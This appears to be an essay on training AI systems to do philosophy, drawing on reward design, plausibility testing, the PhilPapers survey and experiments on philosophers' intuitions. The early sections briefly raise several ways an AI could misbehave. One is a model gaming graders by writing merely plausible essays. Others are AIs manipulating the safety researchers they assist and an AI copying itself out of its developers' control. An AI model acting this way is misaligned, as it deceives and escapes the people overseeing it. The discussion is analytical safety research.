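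So he wants AIs that do "human-like philosophy", meaning philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. This target is agreement with judgments that people have mostly not made yet, so a survey of what they think today could be a very poor measure of it.

He divides the task into capability, meaning that the AI can do this kind of philosophy well, and disposition, meaning that it does so. He expects capability to arrive eventually by default, because an AI that is better than humans at everything will be better at this too. But the weaker systems that people use for safety research before then might lack it.

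*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) gives some support to his optimism about capability. It compares rubrics written by leading models with rubrics written by humans, each listing what a good analysis of a moral case should cover. The models' rubrics captured 83 to 89% of the considerations in the human ones. But listing considerations is easier than weighing them, and the comparison measures agreement with the people who wrote the human rubrics.

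Carlsmith worries more about disposition. An AI might know exactly how people would extend the concept of manipulation but still extend it differently. The choice of reward matters here even for a very capable model, because if graders reward plausible essays, the model can learn to write those instead of the ones it knows people would endorse after thinking harder.

Carlsmith also thinks that people can exaggerate the importance of philosophy to AI safety. People do not need subtle ethics to see that an AI should not kill people or copy itself out of its developers' control. Developers do not have to settle moral philosophy in advance, and an AI whose idea of honesty differs a little from a human's may still be honest in the cases that matter. He would first build AIs that are safe in these obvious ways and then use them to help with the harder philosophical problems. Manipulation is the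 exception to this order, because the AIs helping with the research could already be manipulating the researchers.

### Why ethics is harder to grade than a forecast

Long-range forecasts, and arguments that a new AI system is safe, are also hard to grade when they are made. Nobody in 2026 can check a forecast about 2040. But Carlsmith points out that people can grade shorter-range forecasts, or test safety arguments on systems where a mistake would do less damage. Ethics has no equivalent, because no event ever shows a moral view to be mistaken. People can find out how moral opinion has changed and where it has converged, but this doesn't settle whether the shared opinion is right.

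A reader commenting at Forethought rejected this view of unverifiable subjects. The reader argued that people are confident that stars persist beyond the edge of the observable universe because a well-tested physical theory implies it, and that ethics is no different. Observation does matter to ethics, since studies of nerves and behaviour are the reason hardly anyone now defends Malebranche's conclusion that animals feel no pain. But those studies cannot show how much an animal's pain should count against the benefit of a medical experiment, and that is the part someone designing a reward would need help with.

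Carlsmith would train models on examples of first-rate philosophical reasoning, preferably by people who had to apply a principle to a new case in earnest. He thinks these would be more useful than the theoretical arguments in most academic papers. He would also train models in related skills such as logic, forecasting and legal analysis, and develop tools for inspecting how a model reaches its answers.

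### If there is no objective answer

Carlsmith says "human-like" instead of "correct" because some of these questions may have no correct answer. In his example, existing moral practice might extend to medical experiments on pigs in several ways, none of them uniquely right, and people could still care a great deal which one an AI chose. Training a model would then be more like bringing someone up in a culture than teaching them a science. Aliens might arrive at the same mathematics as humans without having any reason to arrive at the same ethics. He suspects that this also applies outside ethics, such as when people decide whether an old concept still applies after the scientific picture of the world has changed.

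Truth and agreement are then the same target, because the right answer is whatever the relevant people would accept after reflection. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this would make an AI's job easier, because what people would care about under given conditions is a fact that can in principle be verified. Carlsmith worries that a model is less likely to acquire a contingent human practice than an objective one unless someone trains it to. Both may be right, but nobody has yet put people through ideal reflection, and different people might reach different views.

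Someone therefore has to decide whose practice the AI should learn. Carlsmith compares this to the question of whose wishes an AI should serve. He takes no position, except to assume that the answer is some human or group of humans. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Dai called the available choices unattractive. Developers can impose their own philosophical tradition on everyone else without consent, or have AIs reproduce the whole range of traditions, much of which must be wrong because the traditions contradict each other so widely.

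Developers using ordinary reinforcement learning would make this choice without intending to. Suppose 51% of the graders belong to one tradition and 49% to another. Each grader gives 1 to answers in their own tradition and 0 to the rest, and the reward is the average. Answers in the larger tradition get 0.51 and the others get 0.49. If the model writes half its answers in each tradition, the mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so GRPO assigns advantages of +1 and −1. These are the same advantages a unanimous panel would produce, so the model would move toward the majority's philosophy as fast as if there were no minority, unless the developers deliberately rewarded variety or told the model whose tradition to work in.

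### Plausibility as a test

Plausibility is the easiest of the four targets to measure, since any reader can report it. A commenter told Dai that, luckily, AIs can be trained to sound plausible to humans. Dai was not sure whether this was a joke, but replied that such training would make it even harder to tell whether an AI was competent.

The commenter replied that the alternatives mostly rely on plausibility too. Imitating human writing copies people's sense of what is plausible, and passing consistency checks is another kind of plausibility. Even someone thinking alone keeps the ideas that seem good. Dai objected that people who start out confused can come to find any of several incompatible philosophies highly plausible, depending on the path they take. An AI trained to satisfy them could end up with any of these philosophies, with little assurance that it was the true one. He would prefer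 to train the AI in some other way that gives independent reason to expect competence, and use plausibility only afterwards, to catch errors.

Passing a plausibility test is better evidence of philosophical competence when the model wasn't trained to pass it. Suppose a training method that ignores plausibility produces a competent philosopher 30% of the time, and that 90% of competent models and 30% of incompetent ones pass the test. Out of 100 models, 27 competent and 21 incompetent ones pass, so a pass raises the chance of competence from 30% to 56%. If developers instead train directly on the test until 99% of both kinds pass, without making any more of them competent, a pass leaves the chance at 30%. The same can happen gradually if developers keep adjusting a method until its models pass.

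Dai would prefer to get the independent grounds by solving metaphilosophy first, so that developers could design the AI and its training around a good understanding of philosophical reasoning. Nobody has that understanding yet. Without it, he thought some of the commenter's alternatives were better than training directly for plausibility. He was interested in the suggestion of an environment in which good philosophy helps an AI succeed at something else, though the commenter had no idea what such an environment would look like.

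The test itself may also be weak. *Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) reports an experiment in which people tried to distinguish the philosopher Daniel Dennett's answers from those of a version of GPT-3, an early language model. Ordinary participants did little better than chance. Experts on Dennett's work did better, but much less well than the researchers had expected. GPT-3 was a weak model by the standards of 2026, so its success with these readers shows that a model needs little competence to sound like a philosopher.

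A test can also reject too much. Speakers on a Forethought podcast discussed the danger that people would throw out moral reasoning whose results seemed weird to them and lock in something mediocre. Malebranche's circle might have found a plea for the welfare of dogs weird. Another reader of Bentham's Bulldog's post suggested judging the general norms an AI reasons by as well as its answers. That would allow a strange conclusion reached by a sensible method, but people would still have to judge which methods are sensible.

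### Philosophy as literature

Dan Kaufman, a retired philosopher, doubts that philosophy has a product worth optimising. In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (Leiter Reports, August 2026), he attacked the idea that philosophical research exists to build up a "pile of truths", so that only the results matter. He wrote that credible disagreement on every significant question has lasted for millennia and that supposedly refuted theories keep coming back. He thinks philosophy is much more like literature than like a science. In his view, it matters where an idea came from because a work expresses its author's history, outlook and voice, and because subjects such as beauty and obligation presuppose feelings that software lacks.

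If Kaufman is right, two identical texts could differ in philosophical value because a person wrote one and a machine wrote the other. A verifier or reward model scores the text, so its score could not reflect that difference. Eric Schwitzgebel gives authorship a smaller role in *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026). He says a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, but busy readers cannot check everything, and an expert human author is evidence that a text is worth their time. Better AI philosophers would weaken Schwitzgebel's reason for caring about authorship but not Kaufman's.

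In the discussion on Leiter Reports (2026), David Wallace asked whether the value of a book like Dennett's *Elbow Room*, on free will, lies mainly in the process by which Dennett came to write it or in what it did for its readers, most of whom never met him. On the first view, AIs cannot do philosophy. On the second, whether an AI could write a book as good is an empirical question, and Wallace guessed that this would not happen soon. Another commenter pointed out that a book's value to its author differs from its value to readers, so a philosopher could have good reasons to refuse AI help while readers reasonably did not care.

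Another proposal was that AI could help establish smaller truths, such as that a grand theory has an unexpected consequence or that two views are incompatible. These would show which positions are consistent, but not which one is right. A.B. Jimenez-Cordero made a similar point about philosophers' knowledge of which arguments fail. Behaviourism, which equates pain with a tendency to behave in certain ways, has trouble with Hilary Putnam's imaginary "super-Spartans", who feel pain but never show it. That difficulty remains whichever theory of mind is true, and a reward for good reasoning could credit a model for finding it.

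Kaufman replied that he denies only that philosophy makes the kind of progress many philosophers imagine. His view gives a good reason not to have machines write philosophy books. It is less of an answer to Carlsmith, because the AIs he has in mind would have to decide whether a new way of influencing people counts as manipulation even if nobody asked them to write philosophy books.

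## Philosophy as the questions left over once a method is found

Kaufman takes philosophy's millennia of disagreement as a sign that it is a different sort of subject from a science. Another possible explanation is that questions leave philosophy once people learn how to answer them. Bertrand Russell gave this explanation in the last chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), which the online textbook unit *What Is Philosophy?* reprints. He wrote that mathematicians and historians can talk for hours about what their subjects have established, while an honest philosopher has to admit to much less. He thought this was partly because people stop calling a subject philosophy once they can have definite knowledge about it, as had happened with astronomy and psychology.

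Russell did say "partly". He thought that some questions, such as whether the universe has a purpose or whether good and evil matter to anything besides people, would stay unanswered unless the human mind became something quite different.

In a 1956 lecture, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin compared philosophy to a sun that occasionally throws off a piece of itself, which cools into a planet and becomes a science. Mathematics and physics had left long ago and mathematical logic more recently, and he hoped that a science of language would follow. Something like that happened with formal semantics, the mathematical study of what sentences mean, which Chalmers counts among the latest fields to leave philosophy in *Why Isn’t There More Progress in Philosophy?* He calls this process disciplinary speciation, and says it is philosophers' most popular explanation for why their subject has made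 so little progress.

### How computation became a science

The theory of computation is a good case because the step that took it out of philosophy is easy to find. In the seventeenth century, Gottfried Leibniz hoped for a symbolic language in which people could settle their disputes by calculating. In 1879, Gottlob Frege published a notation that let a reader check each step of a proof by its form alone. In 1928, David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that could decide, for any formula of basic logic, whether it is valid, meaning true under every interpretation of its symbols.

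A mathematician could show that such a procedure existed by producing one, but proving that none existed required a definition of a procedure, which nobody had in 1928. Finding one meant deciding how far a familiar concept extends, much like Carlsmith's question about manipulation. Alonzo Church proposed a definition based on his own formal system, but it did not convince the logician Kurt Gödel. Alan Turing started instead from a person calculating with pencil and paper. Such a person can take in only a few symbols at a glance, has a limited number of states of mind, and works in simple steps, like changing a symbol or looking at the next part of the page. A machine can do all of this, so Turing concluded in 1936 that a machine of this kind can calculate anything a person can calculate by following rules.

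With that definition, Turing could answer Hilbert and Ackermann with a proof. Students today usually learn the following version. Suppose a program could tell whether any given program will eventually stop. Somebody could then write a program that runs this predictor on itself and does the opposite, running for ever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs for ever". The prediction is wrong either way, so no such predictor can exist. A formula of logic can express the claim that a given program stops, so a procedure for deciding validity would give us such a predictor, and therefore cannot exist either.

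Lean can check this proof line by line, but it cannot check whether the definition captures "what a person can calculate by following rules", because that idea is informal and no proof can start from it. Mathematicians accept the definition because Turing's description seems right, and because Church, Gödel and Turing started from very different ideas but reached definitions that cover exactly the same calculations. Philosophers are still left with the question of whether everything a mind does is calculation of this kind.

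### What the leftover view means for training

If Russell and Austin are right, then Dai's premise that philosophy lacks fast and accurate feedback is partly true by definition. Suppose philosophers have a hundred open questions and an AI helps them find methods for settling ten. Those ten then become part of mathematics, cognitive science or a new field. Anyone who later writes a test of philosophical ability will draw on the other ninety, which have no answer key, so the AI will appear to have made no progress in philosophy. To know whether AI is getting better at philosophy, researchers would have to fix a list of questions in advance and keep tracking each one even if it moves to another field.

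After 1936 anybody could write an endless supply of checkable questions about computation. A model that practised on them would get good at the theory of computation, but it would get no practice at finding a definition before there was anything to check answers against, as Turing had to. His achievement does not work well as a test question either, since every large model has read about it. Developers could train a model only on text from before 1936 and see whether it came up with a similar definition. But history has few episodes like this, enough for an interesting experiment but far too few for a training run like DeepSeek's.

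The leftover view also explains less than it seems to. Leftover questions are unsettled by definition, but that does not explain why some have stayed unsettled since Plato. Chalmers makes this objection about speciation, the process by which new fields split off from philosophy once they find a method. It may explain why whatever we call philosophy contains more disagreement than other fields, but not why these particular questions have resisted so long. Unless it was just luck, something about the questions must be responsible.

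Chalmers's own partial explanation for why philosophy produces so little agreement is that its premises are easy to reject. Mathematicians start from axioms and scientists from observations that almost nobody will deny, and they still reach surprising conclusions. In philosophy, an opponent can nearly always reject a premise without giving up much, so arguments lead to more sophisticated versions of both positions and seldom to agreement. Chalmers also considers deeper explanations, including that some questions have no objective answer, that the parties are using words differently, and that human minds are badly suited to the work. He thinks each may be partly right, but that they still leave the disagreement unexplained. He adds that if humans are not clever enough, artificial minds might eventually succeed.

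### Questions that stay behind

Sometimes the new science answers a different question from the one philosophers were asking. Psychologists run experiments on memory and perception, and their results have done little to settle how consciousness is related to the brain. Chalmers thinks linguistics has likewise done little to settle the deepest questions about meaning. A model rewarded for predicting the results of psychology experiments might well become excellent at psychology without having anything new to offer on the mind-body problem.

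In other cases the mathematics arrives and the original question survives it. Decision theory has had precise formulas for the value of a choice for decades, and philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem. In this puzzle, a very reliable predictor offers you two boxes. The open one holds $1,000. The closed one holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The predictor has already made its choice. If it is right 99% of the time, then people who take only the closed box win $990,000 on average, and people who take both win

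$$0.01 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 + \$1{,}000 = \$11{,}000$$

The money is already in the closed box or it isn't, and in either case taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more.

A verifier for Newcomb's problem would be easy to build, but it would not settle which choice is rational. A program could simulate the game a million times and use the model's winnings as its reward, which would train it to take one box. Philosophers who take both boxes already agree that one-boxers end up richer, but they deny that this makes one-boxing rational, so using winnings as the reward assumes that they are wrong.

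*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a post on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long been interested in decision theory, raises the question of why academic decision theorists and those on the forum disagree so much. The PhilPapers survey is the best evidence available on what philosophers believe.

### What philosophers agree on

David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the survey in October and November 2020 for PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing. They invited 7,685 philosophers who were either on the regular staff of a department in an English-speaking country or publishing in English elsewhere, and 1,785 completed it. Everyone answered 40 main questions and at least ten of another 60. The table gives the share who accepted or leaned towards each view. The last column, calculated from those shares, gives the chance that two respondents picked at random chose the same listed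 answer.

| Question | Answers | Chance that two agree |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an external world that we can know about? | Yes 80%, idealism 7%, scepticism 5% | 64% |
| Is there a god? | No 67%, yes 19% | 48% |
| Are there moral facts? | Yes 62%, no 26% | 45% |
| Is there free will? | Yes, even if determinism is true 59%; yes, but only if it is false 19%; no 11% | 40% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes 52%, no 32% | 37% |
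| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes 39%, one box 31% | 25% |
| Which theory of ethics is right? | Virtue ethics 25%, consequentialism 21%, deontology 20% | 15% |

(For ethics the figures leave out people who chose more than one theory. Virtue ethics starts from good character, consequentialism from the results of an action, and deontology from duties.)

These numbers probably exaggerate the disagreement in philosophy. Bourget and Chalmers wanted questions that philosophers would recognise, and philosophers spend most of their time on what they disagree about. But they also left out non-Western and non-analytic traditions, because they could not find questions from them that worked as multiple choice, and this probably made respondents look more alike than the world's philosophers are. Respondents agreed more on some practical matters: 82% considered first-trimester abortion permissible, and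 75% considered capital punishment impermissible. It is hard to know how much of that agreement comes from philosophical argument and how much from the politics of academics.

One survey result casts some doubt on even the modest claim that philosophers agree about what is false. Chalmers's standard example of convergence on a smaller thesis is that knowledge is more than justified true belief, as the stopped clock case seems to show. But in the 2020 survey, 24% of those who answered the question about the correct analysis of knowledge chose justified true belief.

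Thirty of the questions had also appeared in a 2009 survey, so Bourget and Chalmers could measure how far each view had gained or lost ground against its rivals among comparable departments. The largest shift was 7.5 percentage points, away from the view that the standard for knowing something is the same in every context. Some of the larger shifts were towards the majority view, as with free will, and others were towards a minority view, so there was no general movement towards agreement. Among people who answered both times, most views moved by less than two points. However, eleven years is a short time in philosophy, and there is no survey from a century ago to show longer-term change.

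Chalmers has no century-long record of agreement among philosophers, so he makes a rough comparison between two lists of problems. Hilbert published 23 open problems in mathematics in 1900, and mathematicians have clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Russell set out the problems of philosophy in a 1912 book, and philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of them. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Hilbert wanted problems that were difficult but within reach, while Russell was describing those left after the manageable ones had become part of the sciences. Still, so large a gap is hard to explain by the choice of lists alone.

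### Have philosophers solved more than they admit?

Only 4% of the respondents said that philosophy makes no progress. Stoljar, in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, defends the majority by looking at how philosophers of the past actually stated their problems. One of his examples is David Hume's argument that induction is irrational, that is, that it is never reasonable to conclude that all emeralds are green because every emerald seen so far was green. Stoljar presents the problem as three claims that cannot all be true:

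1. A reasonable belief about the world is either something we perceive or something that follows logically from what we perceive.
2. Beliefs about the future are neither.
3. Some beliefs about the future are reasonable, such as that I will have dinner tonight.

Hume's argument depends on the first claim, which philosophers have since abandoned. They now accept that evidence can make a belief reasonable by making it probable, without guaranteeing it. So Hume's problem, as he posed it, is solved. Stoljar gives a similar example. René Descartes argued that the mind could not be material, but his argument assumed that matter is nothing but extension in space, which nobody now believes. New problems about induction and the mind have arisen, but every discipline replaces its solved problems with new ones. A 2018 Oxford University Press blog post makes the same point about the philosophy of history,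 where the topic has lasted but the interesting questions have changed.

If Stoljar is right, the leftover view is false as a general rule, because philosophers answered these questions without the questions moving to another field. A published reply with the same main title, *Is There Progress in Philosophy?*, objects that he avoids the historical evidence and so overlooks controversies about the mind that have hardly changed since the seventeenth century. Stoljar's examples are also less useful for designing a reward than for defending philosophy's reputation. His evidence that the first claim is false is largely that philosophers reject it, which he calls "pretty much an article of faith". They may well be right, but a model trained on this answer would learn what philosophers now believe, and the same method would have taught it something different in Hume's day.

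### If philosophy is an ordinary science

Williamson (2005) accepts much of the view that philosophy consists of the questions left over once a method is found for the others. He writes that philosophers tolerate so much dissent that even after somebody solves a problem, an ingenious colleague can challenge an assumption of the solution and still count as doing philosophy. Progress therefore tends to mean founding a new discipline with less tolerance for dissent. On his account, a question can leave philosophy when people agree to stop reopening certain assumptions. A proof checker is an extreme case because it checks proofs against fixed axioms and has no way to evaluate objections to those axioms.

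Williamson also thinks philosophy is much less unusual than philosophers suppose. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a forum post from April 2026, sums up his position in seven claims. Philosophy, like mathematics, is a science but not a natural one. It seeks knowledge, and it studies things such as knowledge or parthood themselves, just as ornithology studies birds and not the word "bird". Its methods differ from those of other sciences no more than those sciences' methods differ from one another, and theoretical physics may be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics. It advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers, most of whom are not geniuses. Williamson usually argues for this view by taking a supposed difference between philosophy and the sciences and trying to show that it misdescribes one of them or is minor.

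The post argues that if philosophers and scientists use largely the same methods, an AI that can carry out scientific research should be able to do philosophy. It adds that if progress comes in small steps, developers could run many copies of a model on separate parts of a problem. The post's author wanted to put the argument forward but thinks that Dai, who expects philosophy to lag, is more likely to be right.

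*Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) helps show a weakness in the plan to divide up the work. Philosophers have broken their big questions into small technical ones, as if to build on each other's findings the way scientists do, yet scepticism persists about accepting a philosophical conclusion on someone else's word. A thousand copies of a model could produce a thousand results in an afternoon, but the results can't simply be combined if each depends on premises that the other copies would dispute. Copies working on mathematics can combine their results because each can submit a proof for checking.

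### The Solomonoff challenge

Dai replied to the post that science has a formal model of ideal reasoning in Solomonoff induction, and mathematics has one in logic and set theory. Both models are far from perfect, he wrote, but philosophy has nothing remotely like them. He asked why, if philosophy is just another science, people understand its nature so much less well.

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. It predicts the next piece of data by averaging the programs' predictions according to these weights. If only two programs fit the data, a 10-bit program that predicts a 1 and a 13-bit program that predicts a 0, the shorter gets eight times the weight, so the probability of a 1 is 8/9.

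Dai's point describes well how far apart the fields are, and Williamson's general arguments do not seem to answer it. It is weaker as a forecast about AI, because only one of his two examples, the formal study of proof, has led to working verifiers such as Lean. The other, Solomonoff induction, could not lead to one directly, since no computer can carry it out. Knowing which programs fit the data requires knowing which programs will ever finish producing it, and Turing showed that no general method can determine this. A field can evidently do without a formal model of ideal reasoning if it has some easy way of catching mistakes. Scientists made discoveries for centuries before Solomonoff, and DeepSeek's programming tasks needed test cases but no formal theory of good programming.

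Philosophy would still lack the automatic marking that DeepSeek's model learned from, even if Williamson is right that philosophers and mathematicians think in much the same way, by guessing at a principle and looking for counterexamples. His view does give some reason to hope that habits learned in mathematics would carry over to philosophy, and researchers can test whether they do.

Solomonoff induction also shows how a question can remain open after it has been formalized. It specifies exactly how to learn from experience, given a preference for short programs. Hume could still ask why we should expect the world to fit short programs, or which programming language we should use to measure their length, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another.

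One attempt to give philosophy a formal model of its own won a prize in an essay competition on automating philosophy and wisdom. Ruthenis, in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, argues that the main obstacle to automating philosophy is the lack of precise definitions for judging whether an attempt at it has succeeded. He starts from the leftover view and asks what people are doing when they turn a confusing subject into a field. His answer is that they look for a small set of concepts that lets them study the parts of the subject separately. In symbols, if $L_1, \dots, L_n$ are the details of a system and $H$ is the proposed set of concepts, then a good $H$ makes the details roughly independent of one another:

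$$P(L_1, \dots, L_n \mid H) \approx \prod_{i} P(L_i \mid H)$$

The small patches of metal in a spinning gear move in closely related ways, but once you know how fast the gear is turning and what it is made of, observing one patch gives you almost no further information about the next. A bad set of concepts fails when people try it on new examples. For example, chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, and had to give it positive weight in some materials and negative weight in metals.

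A program could in principle score a model's proposed concepts this way, which would reward work closer to Turing's than practice on settled questions can. The program would need data to score the concepts against. For phlogiston, the data came from weighing things before and after they burned. For a question like whether an emotional appeal counts as manipulation, the data would have to include people's judgments about cases. The score could then measure how neatly a concept organises those judgments, but not whether the judgments are right.

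## How human philosophers learn without an answer key

Philosophers test their concepts and principles against judgments, usually their own, about particular cases, and they cannot look up whether those judgments are right. Yet many people would trust a professor of ethics over a first-year student on a hard moral question. If that trust is justified, humans can become good at philosophy without an answer key, and AI developers could try to copy whatever philosophers learn from. If it isn't, the human example is much less useful to developers.

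### Chess, weather and ethics

Two psychologists with opposite reputations worked out when experience makes intuition trustworthy. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgments go wrong, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree, but Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), arrived at a shared account. On this account, intuition is recognition. Something in the situation jogs the expert's memory, and the memory supplies the answer. Two conditions have to hold before such answers deserve trust:

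1. The environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues.
2. The person has had a proper chance to learn those cues, which takes practice and good feedback.

Chess meets both conditions. The rules never change, and a careless move often loses a piece within a turn or two. Masters practise for about 10,000 hours and learn to recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained. They predict everyday temperature and rainfall better than hail, which they get less practice at forecasting. Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed political experts for years and found that their long-range forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers.

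Ethics partly meets the conditions. Using a word in two senses is the same mistake in an argument about abortion as in one about taxation, and a colleague can point it out within minutes, so a philosopher can learn to spot it. But philosophers can't check their verdicts on moral cases the way forecasters can check whether it rained. Kahneman and Klein think people in most professions are expert at some of their tasks but not others, which they call fractionated expertise. For example, an auditor may be excellent with unpaid invoices but poor at detecting fraud. Similarly, an ethicist could be an expert critic of arguments without having better moral intuitions than anyone else.

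Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. Something similar could happen in a philosophy department if a professor gave better marks to students who shared an intuition the professor found compelling. Those students would become teachers and referees, and thirty years later the agreement among experts would look like evidence for the intuition. We couldn't rely on the experts' confidence either, because, as Kahneman and Klein point out, confidence often depends on how coherent a person's information is rather than how good it is.

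### The expertise defence

In the early 2000s, some philosophers began running experiments on how people respond to thought experiments. They found that ordinary people's verdicts shifted with things that should make no difference, such as the order of the cases, and some concluded that philosophers should stop relying on such verdicts. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) describe the expertise defence as the most popular reply. Its defenders argue that professional philosophers are experts, like lawyers or mathematicians, so mistakes by people with no philosophical training are weak evidence that philosophers make the same ones.

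Gonnerman, Buckner, Weinberg and colleagues (2010), in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, objected that the defence assumes philosophical training protects people from these errors. They considered whether training might provide better-organised concepts, mastery of established theories, or practice at handling hypothetical cases, and concluded that none of these gave good reason to accept the assumption. They drew on research into other professions, where trainees develop real skill if they get direct feedback and often fail to without it.

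In *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine...*, Bach (2019) argues that evidence of poor expert judgment in those professions does not show that philosophers' judgment is poor. One important difference is that researchers can compare a financial adviser's picks with what the market did, but they have no such record for checking a philosopher's verdicts. They therefore cannot show whether philosophers' verdicts are more accurate than a novice's.

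Williamson replied that the burden of proof was on the critics. They had no evidence, he argued, that training helps philosophers less with thought experiments than with their other tasks, so they had given no reason to distrust thought experiments more than the other tasks. That may be a fair reply in a debate between philosophers, who have to start from some assumptions, but a developer deciding what to train a model on needs positive evidence that skill at thought experiments exists.

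Philosophers don't treat their intuitions much like a skill. If training makes intuitions more reliable, extra practice should improve them further, yet Andow (2018), in *Why Don't Philosophers Do Their Intuition Practice?*, notes that philosophers are reluctant to practise them. Egler and Ross (2018), in *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, think part of the expertise defence still holds if its supporters specify more precisely which kind of expertise they mean.

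### Experiments on professional philosophers

Until the early 2010s, nearly all the experiments used untrained people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested professional philosophers on cases that most ethicists know well. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a sidetrack where it will kill one. In Push, the bystander can stop the boxcar only by pushing a heavy person in front of it. Participants saw the two cases in different orders and rated each action on a seven-point scale. The table gives the share who rated both actions the same.

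| Participants | Saw Switch first | Saw Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD who specialise or are competent in ethics | 50% | 75% |

People who have just condemned the push tend to judge the switch more harshly, but starting with the switch doesn't make people much more lenient about the push. The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected everyone else. Leaving chance variation aside, at least 19% of the philosophers (73 minus 54) would have answered differently if they had seen the cases in the other order.

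The order also seemed to affect which general principles the philosophers accepted. According to the doctrine of double effect, harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect, which would explain why pushing is worse than switching. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers who had seen Switch first endorsed the doctrine, against 46% of those who had seen Push first. When the researchers ordered a second pair of cases, about moral luck, to encourage the same response, the gap grew to 70% against 28%. For ethicists with doctorates it was 62% against 29%. Schwitzgebel suggested that in cases like these, philosophers use their skill mainly to find principles that justify verdicts they reached for other reasons.

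In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether experts with settled opinions and time to think are less influenced by the order in which they see cases. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other fields. They asked half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long over the trolley cases, but the order affected them just as much as it affected the others.

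The order effect was no smaller among philosophers who already knew the cases, claimed expertise on them, or said they already had a stable opinion. Of the professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The comparison included only 99 specialists, so their larger shift may be chance.

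The 2015 study also tested the effect of wording. In one scenario, officials expect a disease to kill 800 people. Program A saves 200 of them for certain. Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody, so it also saves 200 on average. When the options gave the number of people who would be saved, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble. When they gave the number who would die, 79% did. Other academics went from 43% to 83%. (These figures include a similar scenario about a nuclear accident.)

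However, the result about double effect did not replicate. This time 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. The two studies differed in several ways that might explain the different results, including which other cases participants saw. The evidence that philosophers' verdicts on cases are unstable is therefore stronger than the evidence that their principles change to match those verdicts.

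Horvath and Wiegmann tested a wider range of effects in a preregistered experiment, which means they committed to a plan before collecting data. Moral philosophers and laypeople read five scenarios, with wording designed to raise or lower their agreement with a moral claim. In one, a man on a pier can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. The claim was that he should make the noise, and its wording mentioned either the five who would live or the fisherman who would die.

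Across all five scenarios, the wording influenced both groups. It influenced philosophers slightly less, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the scenarios were analyzed separately, the wording clearly affected philosophers only in a scenario like the disease one, while it also affected laypeople in the shark case. Wiegmann later acknowledged that the philosophers' apparent advantage on the shark case would not be significant after correcting for testing several effects at once, though he expected it to replicate. Even if the advantage is real, it is much smaller than a chess master's advantage over a beginner.

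All these experiments record quick verdicts on very short stories. A philosopher writing a paper compares a case with many others, hears objections for months, and may give up the original verdict. Waiting 15 seconds doesn't reproduce that process. If philosophers improve with training, the improvement is more likely to show in this slower work than in their first reaction to a case.

### Does studying philosophy improve thinking?

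Philosophy graduates get high scores on the American admissions tests for graduate and law schools, but this may be because good reasoners choose philosophy. Prinzing and Vazquez (2024) reviewed the evidence in *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?* and found none strong enough to settle whether studying philosophy improves reasoning. Students in the first week of an introductory course were already much better than the general population at questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? Many people answer 100 minutes, but each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes, so the answer is 5 minutes.

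A randomised experiment would help, but few students would agree to have their degree chosen at random. Prinzing and Vazquez (2025), in *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, instead used records of 649,511 students at 804 American colleges and universities, including 4,843 philosophy majors. The records showed considerable self-selection. Each additional standard deviation on the verbal part of the SAT, a test taken before college, raised the odds of majoring in philosophy by 57%.

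To separate this from the effect of the degree, Prinzing and Vazquez adjusted students' final scores for their scores on entry. The entry score was the SAT for the admissions tests, and the student's answers as a freshman for two questionnaires about intellectual habits. This adjustment should remove most of the effect of anything that had raised a student's scores before college, such as a good school or educated parents.

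| Measure in the final year | Philosophy majors' advantage after adjustment, in standard deviations | Philosophy's rank among majors |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate admissions test, verbal | 0.48 | 1st of 57 |
| Law school admissions test | 0.35 | 1st of 57 |
| Graduate admissions test, quantitative | No significant difference | 30th of 57 |
| Self-reported habits such as curiosity and rigour | 0.24 | 1st of 62 |
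| Self-reported openness to other views | 0.21 | 6th of 62 |

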